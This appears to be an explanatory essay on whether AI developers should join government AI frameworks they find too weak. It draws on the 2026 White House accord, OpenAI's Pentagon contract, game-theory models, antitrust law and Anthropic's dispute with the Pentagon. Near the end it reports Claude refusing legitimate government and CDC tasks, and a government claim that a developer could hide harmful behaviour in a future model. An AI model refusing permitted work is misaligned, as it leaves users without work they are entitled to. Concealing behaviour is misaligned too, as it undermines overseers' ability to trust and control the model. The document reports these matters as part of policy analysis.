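# Should AI developers join government frameworks they consider too weak?

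## What is being traded, and between whom?

AI developers, the companies that train and supply advanced AI models, deal with governments under contracts, voluntary accords, testing agreements, codes of practice and ordinary law. Here, "framework" covers all of these and means the terms a government offers or imposes on how developers test, release or sell their models. A developer that thinks a framework's safety terms are too weak has to decide whether to join anyway. Supporters of joining usually argue that a company that joins can improve the terms. Opponents answer that the company gives the government its technology and the benefit of its good reputation, and may get very little in return.

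Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced this choice on September 29, 2026. President Trump hosted the heads of the large AI companies for lunch at the White House, and six companies signed a short text called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Each promised internal controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord created no new legal requirements, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump described it as morally binding. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been among the most vocal supporters of slowing AI development. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei signed and then stressed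 to reporters that the accord was only "a start".

Signing gave companies a say in setting safety standards and deadlines. The signatories had agreed to meet regularly and set the standards, and in early December they and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first dates. Each company is to hire an auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The head of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the September lunch, but neither company signed or was party to the December agreement.

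### What each side brings

A developer can offer a government its models, the engineers who know how to run them, and test results that outsiders have not seen. It can also offer its reputation, which a government can use immediately. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, responded to the accord by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, Basu reported. In return, a government can offer money, legal certainty, some protection from harsher treatment, and a place in the meetings where people write the next version of the terms. The developer makes its commitments when it signs, before it knows whether those meetings will change anything.

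The government is several parties. In the United States, the Pentagon buys models, a unit of the Commerce Department tests them, and the White House brokers pledges. A developer can be in conflict with one of these and work normally with another. Rival developers matter too. If a rival is likely to do what one company refuses to do, the refusal may change little except who supplies the model.

The public carries much of the risk but usually has no part in negotiating these frameworks. In September 2026, a group of policy advocates wrote to Trump about the government's new voluntary arrangement for reviewing advanced models before release, which is based on an executive order of June 2. The text of the arrangement was confidential, and the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the administration to publish it. Until someone publishes it, people outside the process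 cannot judge whether its terms are weak.

### Four kinds of framework

In a procurement contract, the government buys the use of a model, and the contract includes the safety terms. In February 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes the terms. In arguments over such contracts, a "red line" is a use that a developer says it will not permit on any terms. A red line holds only as well as the safeguards behind it, which are technical or contractual limits on what a model will do or what a customer may do with it. The opposite approach is a standard called "any lawful use", which lets the government use a model for whatever the law allows, without further limits from the developer.

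The September accord belongs to a second kind, the voluntary accord, which consists of public promises to a government that carry no legal penalty if a company breaks them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists what can go wrong with such commitments. A company may decline to join, claim to take part but change nothing, do only some of what it promised, or do it in a way nobody can check. The paper examines an earlier set of commitments, which the Biden White House began collecting in 2023 and which 16 companies eventually made. They were meant as an interim measure, which the companies said they would follow until regulations on the same issues came into force.

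Under a pre-release testing agreement, a developer lets a government body examine a model before the public gets it. In the United States, that body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. CAISI signed such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

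A code of practice is a document that companies may sign to show how they will meet a law's general duties. The European Union has one for general-purpose AI models, backed by a statute, the AI Act. Providers must obey the Act whether or not they sign the code, and those that don't sign must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission has had powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. A company that declines the code therefore keeps its legal duties and loses a convenient way of proving that it has met them, whereas a company that declines a voluntary accord in Washington has no duties under it.

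Most of the world's arrangements are still closer to Washington's. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most initiatives to manage AI risk remain voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions are starting to make some of the practices legal requirements.

### Weaker than what?

Calling a framework weak implies comparing it with a baseline, and the people arguing often have different baselines in mind. The relevant baselines are the developer's earlier policy (what it already required of itself and its customers), existing law, and the rule that would otherwise have been adopted, which might be a stricter statute, a looser contract with a competitor, or no rule.

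The assessment of OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon depends on the baseline. OpenAI's stated policy is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The contract lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where no such rule requires human control, the restriction doesn't apply, so the wording is weaker than OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI replied that other safeguards make up the difference, chiefly that its models run only in the cloud and never on the weapon itself.

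The same contract looks somewhat stronger when compared with existing law. Its weapons clause mostly restates duties the department already had, but OpenAI reads the contract as holding the department to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they are later loosened. That reading is easier to defend for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the contract cites by date, than for "Department policy" in general. The contract also gives OpenAI practical controls that no statute provides, such as the right to run its own filters on the system.

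The third baseline is the hardest because it requires guessing what would have happened without OpenAI's deal. Before that deal, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" in place of the limits in its existing contract. If the realistic alternative was another company accepting that phrase with no extra protections, OpenAI's contract is the stronger text. If Anthropic's existing contract would have continued, the comparison is disputable. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was content with that contract and believed it preserved its red lines. OpenAI maintained that its own agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's.

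This last baseline can also move after the signing. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the White House accord asked for some things the companies were already doing or had already promised, so it added little on the first baseline. When the accord was signed in September, the likely alternative at federal level was nothing, since Trump had promised that same day not to support "guardrails". After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, a binding federal law became at least conceivable, although the text of the accord had not changed. However, one academic interviewed in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) expected the administration to veto anything Congress passed.

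Developers who call a framework too weak often mean that it falls short of the rule they would write themselves. This is a fair criticism, and it helps a company decide what to lobby for. But it does not settle whether signing made matters worse, because nobody had offered them their preferred rule as an alternative.

### How much influence a seat carries

Oversight influence is a developer's ability to change how AI rules are written, checked or applied. "A seat at the table" can refer to anything from weak to strong influence.

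Being consulted is the weakest form of influence. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 participants took part in the process that led to the European code, while 13 independent experts drafted it. A participating company could submit comments, but the drafters were free to ignore them.

Drafting the text is worth more, because everyone else then reacts to the drafter's words. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had the idea for the White House accord and circulated a draft before the lunch. Two of the sources in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) said that Nvidia's chief executive and administration officials also helped shape the wording. The text was largely written by the time the other signatories arrived.

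A developer may also hold information the government needs. Officials who want to know what an unreleased model can do depend on the developer for access to it, and often for advice on where to look. This gives the company some leverage as long as access is voluntary. Stanton reported that Amodei, in a November 2026 essay, called for a law requiring all leading developers to give outside evaluators "roughly employee-like access", which would give up much of that leverage.

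A developer has more direct influence when it runs its own safeguards. Under its Pentagon contract, OpenAI operates the software around the model, including classifiers, which are programs that screen inputs and outputs. Its staff with security clearances also work alongside the users. The company therefore has some chance of noticing a forbidden use itself, whereas a developer that only handed over a model would have to take the customer's word.

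The strongest power a developer can have is the ability to stop a use, though how much it can stop varies. A classifier can block a single request, while termination ends the whole arrangement. OpenAI said it could terminate if the government violated the terms, but that it did not expect this to happen. The right to terminate is useful only if the company can detect a violation, can show that it was one, and is willing to lose the customer.

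This ordering ranks kinds of influence by how little the developer needs the government's agreement, and it is a poor guide to how widely each kind applies. A company that can switch off its own model controls only that model, whereas a sentence in an accord applies to every signatory. A developer might therefore reasonably prefer to help draft the accord, even though it has less power there.

A developer with any influence over regulation can be accused of regulatory capture, which means that an industry has, through its own efforts, steered regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Taking part doesn't prove capture, since governments need technical advice and companies have much of the expertise. Whether the charge is justified depends on which way the company pushed and who gained.

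### What a developer can do

A developer has options between joining a framework in full and refusing it. Google signed all three chapters of the European code. Outlook Business (2025) reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the chapter on safety and security, leaving out those on transparency and copyright, and that Meta rejected the code. A developer can also sign and object in public, which is roughly what Amodei did at the White House.

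Negotiation can continue after a contract is signed. OpenAI announced its contract on February 28, 2026, and by March 2 had added language against tracking Americans with commercially bought data. Governments also reopen terms, so a developer that joins on good terms can't be sure of keeping them. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated its August 2024 testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

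A company that refuses a government's terms may have to defend itself, for example by suing. When Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms, it faced a supply chain risk designation. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can shut the company out of defence work. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Anthropic's promise to fight any such designation in court.

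Companies can lobby for a different rule whether or not they have joined. Two months after signing the accord, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for the government to have the power to block their release. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company's defection could put the public at risk.

The same developer may choose different options for different frameworks. Meta refused the European code in 2025 and drafted the American accord in 2026. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European code but left the White House without signing the accord. Anthropic refused one arm of the US government in February, signed with another in September, and by the end of November was asking Congress for something stricter than either had offered.

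## When is joining a weak framework worth its price?

A developer deciding whether to join must compare supplying its models on the weak terms with staying out. Both outcomes are uncertain, and people who disagree about a particular contract are often weighing different parts of the comparison. Giving each part a symbol helps show which ones matter. The comparison counts harms to the public, in an arbitrary unit, and excludes the developer's own revenue. The example values are invented for illustration.

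| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| e | Harm if the developer supplies AI on the weak terms | 2 |
| p | Extra chance that the framework improves because the developer is inside rather than outside | 0.2 |
| g | Size of that improvement | 10 |
| q | Fall in the chance of a stronger rule because of the developer's endorsement | 0.1 |
| s | What the stronger rule would have added | 40 |
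| r | Chance that a rival steps in after a refusal | 0.9 |
| h | Extra harm that the rival does, on top of e | 1 |

### The joining inequality

If the developer joins, the public bears the harm e. The endorsement may also persuade legislators that the problem is in hand, and the expected cost of that is q times s. On the other side, the framework may improve, which is worth p times g. If the developer refuses, a rival may supply the government instead, so the expected harm is r times (e + h). Joining is better when

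pg + r(e + h) > e + qs

With the example values, the left side is 2 + 2.7 = 4.7 and the right side is 2 + 4 = 6, so refusing is better. If the other values stay the same, joining is better only when p exceeds 0.33, meaning that the developer's presence raises the chance of a better framework by more than 33 percentage points.

Endorsement accounts for 4 of the 6 points on the right. If the developer's signature had no effect on later legislation, q would be zero and joining would be better by 4.7 to 2. Joining becomes the better choice once q falls from 0.1 to just under 0.07. Nobody can estimate the political effect of a signature to within three percentage points, so with numbers like these a developer can't tell whether joining is worth it.

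### Replaceability as a quantity

"If we don't, someone else will" is a claim about r, the developer's replaceability. In the example, joining is not justified even if another developer would certainly take its place, because setting r to 1 raises the left side only to 5.

Replaceability does settle the narrower question of whether supplying the model adds to the expected harm. Supplying it adds harm only when r is below e/(e + h), which is two-thirds in the example. If r is 0.9, refusing raises the expected harm from 2 to 2.7, because the likely replacement is worse. But this result also depends on h. If the rival would do no more harm than the refuser, h is zero, and refusing lowers the expected harm from 2 to 1.8.

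Public debate tends to focus on r, which is easier to observe than h. OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract within hours of Anthropic's exclusion (Failure First, 2026), so r was high in that case. The speed of the replacement is not evidence about h. OpenAI claimed to have more guardrails than Anthropic, which would make h negative.

A single value for r also leaves out how soon a replacement arrives and how capable it is. If a rival takes a year to step in or is less capable, the refusal has still prevented some harm.

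### Which estimates to distrust

A developer that runs its own safeguards can learn something about e from its own records. It can judge r partly from what rivals have already agreed to. Estimating p is harder because p is the difference between two probabilities. Suppose the framework has a 50% chance of improving if the developer joins and a 30% chance if it stays outside, lobbying and publishing its objections. Then p is 0.2. A developer that uses 0.5 instead gets a left side of 7.7 and joins by mistake.

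The hardest inputs to estimate are q and s, since both concern a law that may never exist. Estimating them requires guessing what the law would contain, how likely it was to pass, and how much one company's signature reduced that likelihood.

A developer that wants the contract has a motive to overrate every term on the left, particularly p and h. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, observes that each leading company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. They can't all be right. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the related problem of self-interest. When Amodei proposed slowing the industry in September 2026, Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public, so the proposal could have suited the company even if it was sincere.

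Developers that refuse to join have biases too. A company that markets itself as cautious gains reputation by refusing, so it has a reason to underrate r and overrate the stronger law it hopes for. Before deciding, either kind of developer could write down its estimate of p, the changes it expects and a date, and let someone with no stake in the contract check it later.

### Adding a second developer

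The inequality treats r as fixed, but the rival is usually making the same decision. Suppose a government offers two developers the same kind of contract. The payoffs below cover everything each company cares about, including money, so their units differ from those above.

| | Developer B refuses | Developer B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A refuses** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
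| **Developer A accepts** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A expects B to refuse, A should refuse too, because refusing gives A 3 and accepting gives it 2. If A expects B to accept, A should accept, which gives it 1 instead of 0. Either shared choice is stable, and which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these payoffs, A should refuse only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to refuse.

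The result depends on what a lone accepter gets. If it gets 2.5 instead of 2, A needs to be more than two-thirds confident that B will refuse before refusing is the better choice. If it gets 4, A does better by accepting whatever B does, getting 4 rather than 3 if B refuses and 1 rather than 0 if B accepts. Both companies then accept and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by refusing together. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help, because a developer that is certain its rival will refuse still does better by accepting.

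The game that AI developers are playing probably depends on the framework. An exclusive contract that is hard for a competitor to win back looks more like the version with 4. A voluntary accord that latecomers can sign at any time offers a lone signatory less.

Felstead's discussion of pausing AI development contains both diagnoses. It quotes earlier research that describes a race to the bottom on safety, in which each company thinks defecting is in its interest. It also discusses the 2023 open letter that asked all labs to stop large training runs for six months. No lab paused, and Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow. Better information about rivals could help if a lack of confidence was the obstacle, but if each company gains by defecting whatever the others do, someone has to change the incentives.

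### Pledges, equal terms and employees

A believable public pledge can solve the assurance game. If A refuses first and cannot reverse its decision, B gets 3 by refusing and 2 by joining, so it refuses as well. A game in which one player commits and the other responds is called a Stackelberg game. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) uses it to model regulators and AI companies, and the same reasoning applies between two companies. A pledge fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where B would join to get 4.

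Developers have also tried pledges on the pace of development, which pose a similar problem. By June 2026 Anthropic had stated that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This condition spares the company from being the only one to hold back. On September 12, after Amodei called for a slower pace, the heads of the other large labs endorsed the idea within nine hours, by the count of Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to Constantin (2026) in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Such statements give each company more reason to expect restraint from the others. But they are easy to make when no one can check compliance, and Anthropic made its own pledge conditional on verification.

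Identical terms for all developers would reduce the reward for accepting before rivals do. A government that negotiates separately can offer the first company to accept a better price or a larger share of the work, but it can't do this if every supplier gets the same contract. Equal terms also push h toward zero, because a rival under the same limits should do roughly the same harm. This removes much of the argument that a careful company must join to keep out a careless one. The drawback is that weak terms would then apply to every developer.

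Employees can change their employer's payoffs. If accepting alone leads to resignations and makes hiring harder, the lone accepter's payoff drops from 4, and once it falls below 3 the dilemma becomes an assurance game again. Employees can also jointly say what their employers hesitate to say. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that a class action filed that September cites the statement as an early sign of an unlawful agreement between the companies.

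### Why developers can't simply agree to refuse

A binding agreement is the obvious way out of both games, but competition law makes that dangerous. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. But they usually apply a "per se" rule to a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to restrict output, and condemn them without examining their justification.

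Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies these rules to four designs for a joint pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had proposed:

- Each company decides for itself, under public pressure. The legal risk is low, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause when a model fails a safety test. A court could well treat this as an output restriction and condemn it per se.
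- Each company contracts separately with the same outside auditor, whose findings trigger pauses at all of them. The companies would have a better argument for the rule of reason, but one company's failed test still stops another's product.
- A law requires the pause. Complying with it does not violate antitrust law.

Felstead points out that commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defecting would make a pause work but would also prove that an agreement exists.

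Refusing a government's terms differs slightly from pausing, and the closest precedent for a joint refusal comes from criminal defence lawyers in Washington, D.C., described in the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Assn* (1990). In 1983 about 100 private lawyers handled most of the court-appointed defence work for people who could not afford counsel, at $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. The mayor told them there was no money for a raise. They agreed to take no new cases, and on September 6 about 90% of them stopped. A judge later found that "there was no one to replace" them. Within ten days officials thought the criminal courts were close to collapse, and on September 20 the city council raised the rate to $35.

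The lawyers had pushed r close to zero by acting together, and the government gave way in two weeks. The Supreme Court then held that the boycott was illegal per se. The lawyers had argued that better pay would improve the defence of poor clients, but the Court ruled that social justifications did not make the restraint any less unlawful. Their wish for new legislation did not help them either, because the right of competitors to lobby a government together did not protect a boycott meant to extract higher prices from it.

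AI developers could try to argue that their case is different. The Court contrasted the lawyers, who wanted an economic advantage for themselves, with participants in a civil rights boycott, which the First Amendment protected. Developers holding out for limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons would not be asking for more money. However, they would still be competitors withholding a product from a customer, and safety has a poor record as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association defended the ban on competitive bidding in its code of ethics by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument. Even a company that expected to win would face years of litigation and the risk of triple damages.

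It takes little to attract an antitrust suit. Four subscribers to AI services filed a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18, six days after the chief executives' mostly public exchange. They object to the alleged agreement. They accept that a company may slow down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

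Amodei had anticipated the antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for one. Senators had already sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration was hostile to a broader exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked both Congress and regulators for protection so that they could coordinate a slowdown. "Moat-digging" here means leading firms protecting their position against newcomers.

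Most of the independent antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the enforcement agencies would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reported that the agencies had opened an inquiry in February into new guidance on collaboration between competitors.

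For now, developers can refuse independently, explain their reasons in public and lobby together for a better rule. They would need government permission to agree safely on a joint refusal, possibly from the same government whose terms they want to refuse.

### Exit, voice and dependence

A developer that has joined can still object, and p is supposed to work through those objections. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of when objections succeed. When a firm or other organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Complaints have more force when the people in charge believe that the complainer might leave, so a member who would never leave is easy to ignore. Loyalty, an attachment to the organisation, delays exit and gives complaints time to work.

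Exit can also fail, which is a serious argument for staying. One of Hirschman's starting points was the Nigerian state railway, which performed badly even though customers could send their goods by truck. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to trucks and stopped complaining, and the railway could rely on public money, so it did not need to win them back. Similarly, a government with several AI suppliers loses little capability when its most safety-conscious one leaves, and it no longer has to deal with its most persistent critic.

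Staying helps only while the threat to leave is credible, and a government contract tends to make it less credible. The developer hires staff with security clearances, builds software for one customer and comes to rely on the revenue. The government may also be able to punish departure, as the supply chain risk designation against Anthropic showed other suppliers. As leaving gets harder, officials have less reason to act on a complaint, and p falls. Suppose p was 0.4 when the developer signed, with the other example values unchanged. Joining was then right, because the left side was 6.7 and the right side was 6. If dependence later halves p, the left side drops to 4.7 and the original case for joining no longer holds.

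A developer that was wrong to join can still be right to stay a year later. If leaving cannot take back the endorsement it has already given, qs drops out of the decision, and the comparison becomes 4.7 against 2, which favours staying. The developer can repeat this reasoning every year after that. Hirschman described something similar among officials who remain in an organisation that is doing public harm. As the harm grows, they can become more convinced that they must stay to prevent worse.

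Before signing, a developer can partly protect itself by keeping the contract to a small share of its revenue and stating which violation would make it leave. It can also plan to leave publicly and explain why, which might undo some of the harm from its endorsement.

The agency can also come to depend on the developer. If it has built its daily work around one model, replacing that model may take months. During that time, r is low and the developer's complaints carry more weight than they did before it signed. The agency can end that advantage by bringing in a second supplier.

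## What did Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms achieve?

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, well before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to help bring AI into the department's work. The fullest account of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed.

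Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon knew about the limits when it granted the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

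### The demand and the two red lines

In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered that "any lawful use" language go into every contract for AI services.

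Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Amodei gave a different reason for each in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

Amodei argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of any person's life, and do so for the whole population. A contract that allows any lawful use would therefore allow much of the surveillance Anthropic wanted to prevent.

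Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human, was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that current models were not dependable enough to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted. This objection could lapse as models improve, but the one about surveillance would not, because better models make that kind of surveillance easier.

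### What each side offered

Amodei negotiated with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026 became public on June 30 in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) concluded that the two men were arguing about who decides how the military uses advanced AI, since Anthropic was willing to supply it.

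Anthropic's main offer was to give up every restriction except two. On January 15 Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the proposed limits. He said Anthropic based them on its knowledge of how its models fail and was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree.

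Anthropic had shown some flexibility on the red lines. According to Michael, its leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but Michael later cited it as evidence that the company wanted an "approval role" in military operations.

The Pentagon conceded less. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of "all lawful use cases", though he did trade draft contract language with Amodei. On March 3, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a security risk. The next morning, Michael sent Amodei an updated draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email suggests that Michael, the Pentagon's own negotiator, thought the remaining gap was small. But Hegseth had announced five days before the email that the Pentagon's position "will never waver", so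 Michael may not have been able to deliver a deal.

### From deadline to designation

When Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could force Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

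Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

President Trump responded about an hour before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, he posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have covered business unrelated to defence.

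The formal letter reached Anthropic on March 4 and was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said it applied only to the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. He promised to keep supplying the military at nominal cost during the transition, and apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post that called the safety terms of OpenAI's new Pentagon deal "safety theater".

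### The government's case

Hegseth's main argument was that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, not technology executives. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. In his March 2 memorandum officially justifying the designation, Michael argued that restrictions going beyond the law would give a supplier an operational veto. On this view, Congress, the courts and the president already limit what the military may do, and a private company has no standing to add further limits.

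Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, Thayer (2026) made a more practical version of the argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but argues that when a supplier of essential technology keeps control over its lawful uses, commanders can't be certain what the technology will do for them.

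The government also had examples of Claude refusing work. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. The government repeatedly cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, so the incident is weak evidence about the version built for national security. But it does show that a model can refuse legitimate work when nobody intended it to, which is a serious fault in a military tool.

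Michael's most alarming claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The government dropped this claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it has no access to models once the Pentagon has deployed them. The government then argued that Anthropic could hide harmful behaviour in a future version. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque" at a hearing on July 30.

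Opacity is a problem with every advanced model. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it and decides when to install it, whoever the supplier is. The government justified singling out Anthropic by citing a loss of trust, based on the company's criticism in the press and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

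### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes. It could challenge the designation under section 3252 of the defence code in an ordinary trial court. Challenges under section 4713, part of a 2018 supply chain security law, go directly to the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

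| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| **Other measures under review** | Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on business with contractors | None |
| **Early ruling** | Blocked the measures on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| **Main ruling** | For Anthropic on most claims, August 27 | For the Pentagon by 2-1, September 25 |
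| **Reason for the government's action** | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Lin ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speech that the First Amendment protects. She relied partly on the wording of the announcements, which attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology, and partly on their timing. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for two years without recording any supply chain concern. Hegseth first raised the designation after the press had reported the dispute, and the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement.

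Lin also found that the designation did not fit the statute. Section 3252 covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. She read this as aimed at covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered a milder measure.

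Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the result as protecting Anthropic from retaliation without giving it any right to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's access to AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the panel also acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult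 questions".

Judge Gregory Katsas's September opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, whether the department or its contractors used it. Both judges had stressed AI's unpredictability at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The opinion left it to the president and the secretary to balance the competing risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented.

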